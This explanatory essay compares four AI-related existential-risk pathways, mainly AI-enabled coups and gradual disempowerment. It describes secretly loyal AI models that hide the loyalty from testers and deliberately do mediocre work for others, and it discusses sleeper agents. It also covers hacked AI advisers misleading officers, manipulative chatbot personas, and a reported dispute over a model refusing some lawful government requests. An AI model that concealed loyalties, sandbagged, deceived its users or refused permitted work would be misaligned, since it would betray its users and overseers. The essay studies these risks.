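# Power concentration, gradual disempowerment, engineered pandemics and infrastructure collapse: comparing four pathways from AI to existential catastrophe

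## What are the four pathways, and what makes a catastrophe existential?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to one, researchers have written most about misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems take control in pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Four other pathways from AI to catastrophe do not depend on AI systems having such goals. A small group of people could use AI to seize lasting power. People could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and the state. Someone could use AI to make a pathogen and start a pandemic. Attacks or failures could bring down the electricity, water and communications that modern societies run on.

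### What counts as existential

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (one person, a locality, the whole world) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Terminal outcomes include death, but also life imprisonment and permanent slavery, because these also take away the life people might have had. Bostrom therefore defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

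The most important word here is "permanently." Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) divided existential catastrophes into three kinds by what they would leave behind: a world without humans, a world that has permanently lost civilization, and a world where civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. An example of the first is Bostrom's "doomsday virus", which would spread unnoticed for a long time before killing those it infected. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord illustrated the second with a disaster that wrecks the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. His example of the third was "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

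Ord calls the third form unrecoverable dystopia. Permanent loss of control over the future is a broader description that suits AI better, because people might lose the power to change course without anyone setting out to oppress them. But losing control is catastrophic only if the future then turns out badly, and it might not. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that an AI without feelings could displace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

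The death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it, like the Black Death, as catastrophic and not existential, because societies recovered. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a thought experiment in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone starves. Most of the loss occurs long before the eruption, when escape from the regime becomes impossible. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that some transitions to a lasting dystopia could happen with little or no bloodshed or economic damage.

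Bostrom's standard ranks a quiet takeover above the worst massacres in history, and not everyone accepts it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls his bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and objects that it demotes historical violence on a planetary scale. Bostrom had anticipated some of this objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. The objection is stronger against people who use the category as a complete guide to what deserves attention. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the rest to rebuild would fall outside the definition, even though it would be the worst event in recorded history.

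A harder problem is that nobody can observe whether a catastrophe is permanent. Greaves imagines an evaluator shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks likely to last forever. The evaluator would naturally call it an existential catastrophe but could not be certain, since the dictatorship might still fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise the same difficulty with a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

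Suppose, for example, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and there are no other risks. If the regime takes over and leaves a 5 percent chance of escape, expected value drops from 100 to 5. If that chance later disappears, expected value drops from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two existential catastrophes, because each wipes out most of the expected value that was left. They call an escape, which would bring expected value back to 100, a "eucatastrophe".

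Under the expected-value definition, the question is how likely recovery is, rather than whether the catastrophe is permanent, and people can at least argue about that likelihood with evidence. The definition still requires moral judgement. Greaves notes that some views in population ethics do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, and that people who hold them may still regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. A ranking of the four pathways can therefore depend on ethics as well as forecasts.

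### The four pathways

Power concentration means that a small group of people, perhaps from a government, an army or an AI company, gains vast, unchecked power over everyone else. Rulers have always relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but AI systems could take over their work and obey. If the group uses AI in this way to seize a state illegitimately, that is an AI-enabled coup. Everyone outside the group loses any say over what happens next, possibly for good.

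Gradual disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. Companies and governments choose AI over people wherever it is cheaper or better, and as these choices add up, people lose the leverage they had because they were needed. Grey and Segerie place this kind of harm among systemic risks, which no single actor intends.

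An engineered pandemic starts when a person, group or state releases a pathogen that people deliberately made or modified, or when one escapes from a laboratory. AI contributes uplift, which means it increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The immediate loss is of lives, but the pandemic would be existential only if it killed everyone or left too few survivors to rebuild.

Infrastructure collapse is a wide and lasting failure of electricity, water, communications, payments or transport. Attackers could use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the systems that run these services. A collapse could also happen without an attacker, through a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or model. Losing these services would harm the people who depend on them, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever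 restore them.

Versions of all four pathways fit into Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential disasters. He sorted them into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never develops further), shrieks (an advanced civilization achieves only a narrow band of what was possible) and whimpers (an advanced civilization slowly loses the things we value). His bangs include a lethal engineered virus, and his crunches include the permanent collapse of technological society. One of his shrieks is a form of power concentration, in which the few people who control the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) choose its goals and form a world government. Gradual disempowerment only loosely resembles a whimper, because Bostrom was thinking of evolutionary pressures on a civilization far more advanced than ours, and people could lose their influence well before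 that stage.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two kinds of causal story. In the decisive story, which is the conventional one, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. She cites Ord as a clear exponent of this view, since he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". In the accumulative story, smaller AI-related disruptions build up and wear down society's resilience, until a trigger that a more resilient world would have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

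She lists three differences between them. In the decisive case, the disruption starts from one superintelligence, it spreads everywhere at once, and the damage accelerates in one direction. In the accumulative case, the disruption starts from many AI systems and spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and the damage builds through setbacks that feed each other, with partial recoveries along the way.

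The four pathways do not fit neatly on this scale. Kasirzadeh lists AI-assisted bioterrorism among the harms that accumulate, although an engineered pandemic looks decisive because one release is followed by worldwide spread. The decisive hypothesis has a superintelligence as its cause, which a person with a pathogen and a helpful AI model is not. Infrastructure collapse is also hard to place, because a single attack can start it in an afternoon, but the dependence that makes the attack so damaging takes years to form.

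Gradual disempowerment has the most purely accumulative causes of the four pathways. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends with a trigger and a collapse, but disempowerment requires neither. Economic output could keep growing and infrastructure could keep working while human preferences had less and less influence on what happens.

Of the four pathways, power concentration fits Kasirzadeh's distinction worst, because the distinction ties the number of causes to the pace of the damage, and a group with a single plan can take power slowly. Grey and Segerie class power concentration as an accumulative risk, in which control of AI narrows to fewer and fewer hands. In Bostrom's version, a superintelligence arrives suddenly and takes over the world on its owners' behalf. A group could seize power in a day, or over a decade in which it collects contracts, offices and computing capacity one at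 a time. Even a one-day coup might rest on long preparation, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

It is also unclear whether accumulative harms would count as existential, since humanity survived the fall of past civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any of them, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence of how far a shock can travel, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies recovered. An accumulative account needs a separate reason why recovery would fail.

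### How misaligned AI takeover differs

In a misaligned AI takeover, the AI's own aims prevail. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody, including its builders, wanted that result, whereas in power concentration some people get exactly what they wanted. In gradual disempowerment, no one's plan prevails. In an engineered pandemic AI is an attacker's tool, and in infrastructure collapse it is a component that fails.

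Asking whose aims prevail sorts the textbook cases, but some cases mix the pathways. A junta might hand its army to AI systems that obey only until they no longer need to, turning a human coup into a delayed AI takeover. A misaligned system might release a pathogen or cut off electricity to further its own aims. A society that has handed most decisions to AI may have no clear moment when it lost control. Ord made a related point to Fitch when he wondered whether people might already have ceded power to a system that outperformed them at almost every task.

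Researchers also divide the pathways differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, groups gradual loss of control with sudden loss of control, which places something close to gradual disempowerment alongside takeover. Grey and Segerie group disempowerment with power concentration and keep misalignment separate. They also acknowledge that misuse can enable misalignment, and that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one published inventory fit no single category. Anyone who adds up separate probabilities for these pathways has to assign each mixed case to one pathway to avoid counting it twice.

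### Dimensions of comparison

Chin offers seven dimensions for describing harm from AI: whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether its source is human or AI, whether one agent or several interacting agents are responsible, whether the causal chain is linear, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin describes a person deliberately misusing a capable model, with a direct path to harm. Chin also marks the reach of these weapons as internalized, meaning the harm stays mostly with those directly involved. That looks mistaken, because a contagious disease spreads to outsiders.

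Chin's seven dimensions leave out speed and reversibility, which both matter a great deal in judging whether a catastrophe is existential. Six dimensions are better for comparing these pathways: intent, number of actors, AI capability required, speed, reversibility and kind of evidence.

Intent clearly separates a coup from gradual disempowerment, but the distinction is less clear for other pathways because they can involve accidents. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected. The number of actors ranges from a lone attacker or a small group to millions of people making ordinary choices, and it affects who could stop the process. The AI capability required affects how early a pathway becomes possible, since helping one person through laboratory work may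 take a much less capable system than replacing a civil service.

Speed includes both how fast the harm unfolds and how early the point of no return arrives. After that point nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and it may come long before anyone notices damage. Reversibility determines whether a disaster is existential, and the pathways become irreversible in different ways. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how they start causing damage, how they reach global scale and how they reach everyone. A pathogen must reach the last isolated community to cause extinction, while a dictatorship only has to make sure that no community can successfully resist it.

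The four pathways also differ in the kind of evidence available. For engineered pandemics, researchers can test how much an AI model helps someone with a biological task. For infrastructure collapse, engineers can study past blackouts. For power concentration, historians can study many past coups, though none was carried out with an army of machines. The case for gradual disempowerment rests mainly on economic and political argument, because no society has yet stopped needing most of its people.

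## How could a small group use AI to take power and keep it?

Soldiers and officials can refuse a ruler's orders, stall or warn someone, and a country stops functioning if most of its people stop working. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic regime because so many people were unhappy with how they governed.

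Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free rulers from their dependence on other people. Their paper for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers and labourers. No AI system can do all of this today, and no AI-enabled coup has occurred, so the case for worrying about one rests on argument and indirect evidence.

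### How much labour could one project command?

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system that matches a human worker. Because the copies would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will by then use each computing operation as efficiently as the human brain does, and nobody knows whether it will. If AI were a thousand times less efficient, the same computers would supply the equivalent of 5 to 50 million workers, still more than three times Amazon's workforce.

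Most of these workers would exist only as software. They would need robots to guard a building or clear a street. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots that match people at every physical task are still a long way off, so AI will probably be able to do the work of planners and hackers before it can replace infantry.

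### Loyalty and access

A huge AI workforce threatens a constitution only if it serves the wrong person. The simplest way this could happen is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Leaders could do this without planning a coup. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think stricter ethical rules would slow the work. In a crisis, an army might rush to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

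A president has a plausible claim to that obedience. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but was not confident that the text forbids one. Militaries already build their AI systems to follow instructions and leave questions of legality to human operators. If an army automates without changing its rules, its machines will therefore follow orders without judging whether they are legal.

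The head of an AI company has no such claim on an army and would have to hide any loyalty built into its AI. Today that would take a lot of technical work, and someone would probably notice. Once AI systems do the research, an executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to the systems they design. An army that bought one of these descendants might test it carefully and still find nothing, because the tampering would have happened long before the sale and the company's AI would have worked hard to get it past the tests.

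Someone could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the projects for security reasons. Fewer people inside each project may also have access to its best models, as companies restrict dangerous capabilities and need fewer human researchers. Chief executives and heads of state are best placed to demand exemptions from those restrictions.

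These dangers reinforce each other. AI systems that do research and openly obey a chief executive could tamper with later systems to make them secretly loyal. A secretly loyal system could then give its master full help while deliberately doing mediocre work for everyone else.

### From advantage to takeover

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and some needed only a few battalions. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers do not want to fight each other, so during a coup they try to join whichever side is going to win. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won. They may capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or gather the generals in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Officers who oppose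 the plan keep quiet because each thinks the others support it.

For the same reason, a plotter would not need to control most of an automated army. Davidson told AXRP that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The systems in that 10 percent might be openly loyal to the plotter, secretly loyal or hacked. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the army's systems and reused the same software, because a few flaws would then make many machines vulnerable. Even an army of human soldiers could be at risk if its officers all relied on the same AI adviser. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the adviser so that it tells every officer at the same moment that the coup has already succeeded.

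Singh's theory also suggests a defence. Human soldiers give in because each is guessing what the others will do. A machine built to resist any unlawful seizure of power, whoever seemed to be winning, would not be swayed by a radio broadcast falsely claiming victory. So what the uncommitted 90 percent would do matters at least as much as who controls the 10 percent.

A group with no hold over the army could try to build its own force. Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had staged a coup. He reasoned that manufacturers need the state's soldiers to operate their weapons, and that any one army buys from several companies. An AI company with fully automated factories would not need the soldiers, and it might have no serious competitor. In another Forethought scenario, a company grows enormously rich from automation, the government tries to break it up, and the chief executive orders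 a robot workforce to make thousands of tiny drones that neutralise key officials. This is the most speculative of the routes, because AI would have to design the weapons, build them and hide the work from a state with strong reason to look for it. A head of state could build a smaller force by abusing military procurement to equip a personal guard.

An elected leader can carry out much of a power grab in public. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and Davidson cites it as the clearest case of leaders filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check on them remained. AI could speed up each stage of this process. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader pursue every opponent for every minor offence. AI systems would replace officials who might now leak, stall or resign, and would do none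 of those things. A leader with better AI than the opposition would also get better advice on which rule to bend next.

The elected leader's route has the most recent precedent of the three and needs the least secrecy. A president can openly claim the right to be obeyed, while a company that hid a loyalty in its models could be exposed years later if someone invented a better test and ran it on an old copy. However, democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, according to Hadshar's profile.

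### Holding on

AI could also help a ruler keep power after a takeover. The officers in Ghana had to give way because they could not run the country without everyone else. If machines did the work and the policing, a general strike would do the ruler little harm. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have also depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. A ruler with loyal AI could replace these people too, including those who helped with the coup, and might then hold power indefinitely.

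A coup in a single country would leave the rest of the world outside the ruler's control. Forethought worries most about a coup in the country that leads in AI, which is currently the United States and might later be China. Davidson does not expect a democratic United States to use AI to dominate everyone else, partly because competition among American companies selling AI abroad would keep its price down. A dictator could force all of those companies to charge other countries as much as possible, or to stop selling to them.

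The result might not be terrible for everyone. Hadshar accepts that AI could make people rich even if they had no political power, and that a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. She does not find this very comforting, because people who are willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits, and nothing would force even a well-meaning ruler to stay well-meaning. A benevolent dictator could also impose one set of moral beliefs on the future. She asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy.

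### Taking power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated while elections continue. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a possible future America in which political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe about questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

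Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because happy and healthy people work better and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have more reason to please those companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable to their people.

In an extreme case, one country or company could outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grows by 30 percent a year, while the others grow by 3 percent. After about 25 years it would produce 99 percent of the total. 80,000 Hours presents this kind of outcome as possible but full of complications. The obvious one is that the leader would have to keep everyone else from catching up for all that time.

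People can resist only if they notice what is happening. Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for things that could stop them from understanding events and acting together, whether or not anyone intends it. Companies might keep their best systems secret. Events might also move too fast for people to follow without AI advisers, and those advisers could favour the companies that built them. In her main scenario, a fictional company called Apex AI plans a merger that would give it 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block it. A powerful government council relies on Apex's AI, and its economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, so the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest.

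Qureshi asked why anyone would trust what an AI told them about powerful people. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust some of what they read on the internet, and that journalists and judges may have no other way to keep up. She conceded that if AI advice became bad enough, people might stop using it, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people. Davidson recalled an experiment in which AI-written posts on a Reddit debating forum scored close to the top percentile of human users for persuasiveness. But he was speaking from memory, and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, believed the researchers would never publish the study because it broke the forum's rules. Persuading strangers on a forum also falls far short of controlling what a whole society believes. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied part of her argument.

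The outcomes of these slower routes are also less certain. Hadshar describes outcomes ranging from control by a handful of people to control by a fairly broad set of organisations that elections no longer restrain. The broader outcome looks more like gradual disempowerment than dictatorship.

### Signs of concentration in 2026

A few companies dominate the AI industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. The best models have also come from a few developers. Forethought found in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific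 knowledge.

These figures are good evidence that a few companies could cut off everyone else, but weaker evidence that one group is close to controlling everything, because different companies dominate different stages. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and developers such as Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from the cloud companies. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1 percent of global output. To get far ahead of the rest, one group would need something to speed up its progress, most likely AI that does AI research.

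Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads". In September 2026 the company reported that the share was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The index also does not measure whether an executive could give the AI an order without other people finding out, which is what matters most for a coup. A company could automate nearly all of its research and still have staff checking what the AI had done.

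There is less experimental evidence on secret loyalties. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them. Others have studied how auditors might find a model's hidden objectives. This work shows that a model can conceal an aim, but Forethought describes the deception developers can train into today's models as basic and easy to discover. A coup would need a loyalty that passed through several generations of models and went undetected by people testing for it.

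### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought openly over who sets the limits on military AI. The department had a $200 million deal with Anthropic and used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. At the time Claude was the only AI authorised to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

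Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which stopped contractors from using its products in their work for the military.

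Anthropic lost its contract and filed two lawsuits. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* described how OpenAI filled the gap by extending its own Pentagon contract. The deal's first wording would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared, and OpenAI quickly changed it. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal.

The courts have disagreed so far. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She left open the larger question of whether a company's choices about how others use its technology are themselves protected speech, as Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed briefs against the Pentagon, pointed out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. On 25 September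 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). That court applied a different, broader law that does not require malicious intent, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media. Lin's order remained in effect.

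This dispute tests one of the proposed safeguards, although nobody involved was trying to stage a coup. Forethought recommends writing limits on government use into contracts, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon did not need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could drop the company and turn to a competitor, which it did. Contract terms will restrain a government only if it has no other supplier or if the other suppliers insist on the same terms.

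The Pentagon's complaint also has some merit, since an unelected company was deciding what an elected government's military could do. Guariglia disliked that arrangement too, and blamed Congress for leaving limits on surveillance to private negotiations between the military and an AI company.

### What might prevent a takeover?

Competition between AI companies should help. Davidson told AXRP that even two independent laboratories would give much of this protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk with several. That seems right, at least for heads of state, because checks for secret loyalties don't protect against a president who openly demands obedience.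 A government can also use one supplier to replace another, as the Pentagon showed.

An army could also use AI that follows the law and refuses illegal orders, which is one of Forethought's main recommendations, but commanders may not want it. According to PJ Media, court records describe Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's worry that the model might fail during a lawful mission. A commander in a hurry may fear both kinds of refusal, even though refusing a lawful request is different from refusing an illegal order.

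Someone also has to decide what the law requires when a president, a legislature and the courts disagree. If every machine deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson suggested that AI could instead predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Filan raised a different problem: machines that always obey the law could make countries too rigid. The United States, for example, began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson thought this was a good point and said he had not considered how much good has come from lawbreaking. He added that anyone who automates an army can no longer leave open which side it will take in a constitutional crisis.

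Existing institutions might resist. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, and Hadshar accepts that the normal response of regulators, voters and the press could be enough. But she questions whether they would understand what was happening and act together in time. She told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. Venezuela's checks and balances failed even though its leaders had no advanced AI.

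Some defences could also shift power from one group to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but gives officials more control, which they could abuse. Audits for secret loyalties could remove a check on government. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to switch off its systems if a government misuses them, and a good audit would remove that ability too.

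The most basic objection is that all of this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its December 2025 level. Davidson expects AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because it is harder to give a model clear feedback on whether a political plan worked. He also thinks an automated army would contain hundreds of specialised systems, and that it might be very hard for one company's AI to gain control of them all unnoticed.

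This objection applies more strongly to some routes than others. Building a secret army would require AI that can do almost everything, while an army that obeys the president would require only machines that can replace soldiers. Surveillance and selective prosecution require even less capable AI, so an elected leader could begin dismantling checks on their power well before the other routes become possible.

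Finally, plotters might fear their own AI. Filan argued that an executive who had built a secretly loyal system should wonder whether it had secret aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have good private tests for such aims, and a company already selling its AI widely had evidently accepted the risk. But he granted that a plotter would want to push the AI into the army faster than rival companies could deploy theirs, and that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to rush. Forethought points out that a plotter who misjudged the risk could still seize power, if only for a while.

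## How could people lose influence without anyone seizing it?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. In a coup, by contrast, someone ends up holding the power that everyone else has lost. The same team presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

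The argument makes six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape everyone's lives. At present they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
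3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human wishes together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect what happens. In the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

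The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People notice elections but rarely notice the influence they have from being needed, because nobody has lived in a society that could do without people. Rulers have confiscated property, abolished rights and organised genocides, yet they have always needed people to grow food, fight and keep records. Kulveit and colleagues think this need left people with some influence even under terrible regimes, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The claim is hard to test because no society has ever run without people.

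### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and for more than a century about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour. So people mostly decide what the economy produces through their spending, and they earn most of that money by working. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too.

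Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to enter. If AI can both do the sum and decide which sum is worth doing, people may have no better job to move to.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would push companies to replace workers with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. A firm that makes a person approve every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. Even expecting automation could speed it up, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills they think AI will soon replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people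 then makes AI more necessary.

Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last human task.

Workers can also lose influence without losing any money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Total wages are still 60, so if prices and the number of workers stay the same, the average worker can buy as much as before. But the income that goes elsewhere has grown from 40 units to 940, or from two-thirds of total wages to almost 16 times total wages.

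In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, or even get richer through benefits and investments, while businesses respond less and less to what people want. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might go into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. In the example, this could happen if whoever controls the 940 units bids up the price of land and electricity that the workers also want, so the workers' 60 units buy less than before. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Some things, such as entertainment from AI companions, could stay cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

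### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media, and they treat it as something that evolves. Ideas compete for people's attention, and useful ones such as recipes or money often spread because they help the communities that adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but the harm they could do has been limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others.

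AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so an ideology hostile to human survival could keep spreading even while it destroyed the people who believed it. AI could also test far more variations of a message than human writers could, and find the ones that exploit people's weaknesses before a society learns to recognise them.

The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality with a little prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it was mostly people who spread it, so it is a weak example of a culture that operates without human involvement. But it shows that a pattern can survive partly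 because models can easily reproduce it.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture by comparing humanity's possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists in these communities have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors, and some traditions are flourishing, but the communities have little influence over the states they live in. Human art could similarly flourish while AI systems shaped most of what people believed.

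### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their people. Kulveit and colleagues add that the demand for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. When governments need their citizens less, they can become less responsive, as in the resource curse, where rulers can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

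If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, democratic governments could drift in the same direction without planning to escape their voters' control. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws meant. An oversight board might find a decision too complicated to check without another AI's help. Meanwhile, public services could improve and crime could fall, which would give voters little reason to object.

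In the absolute version, the state treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk and removes it. Citizens then live under rules they cannot understand and cannot revolt because automated security forces predict and stop unrest.

### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose influence over the state even if it taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages. People who once supported the state with their taxes would instead depend on it for their income, which would also give the government more power over them.

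Other remedies have a similar weakness. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide which content is harmful, and that gives it more control over what people think. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate them.

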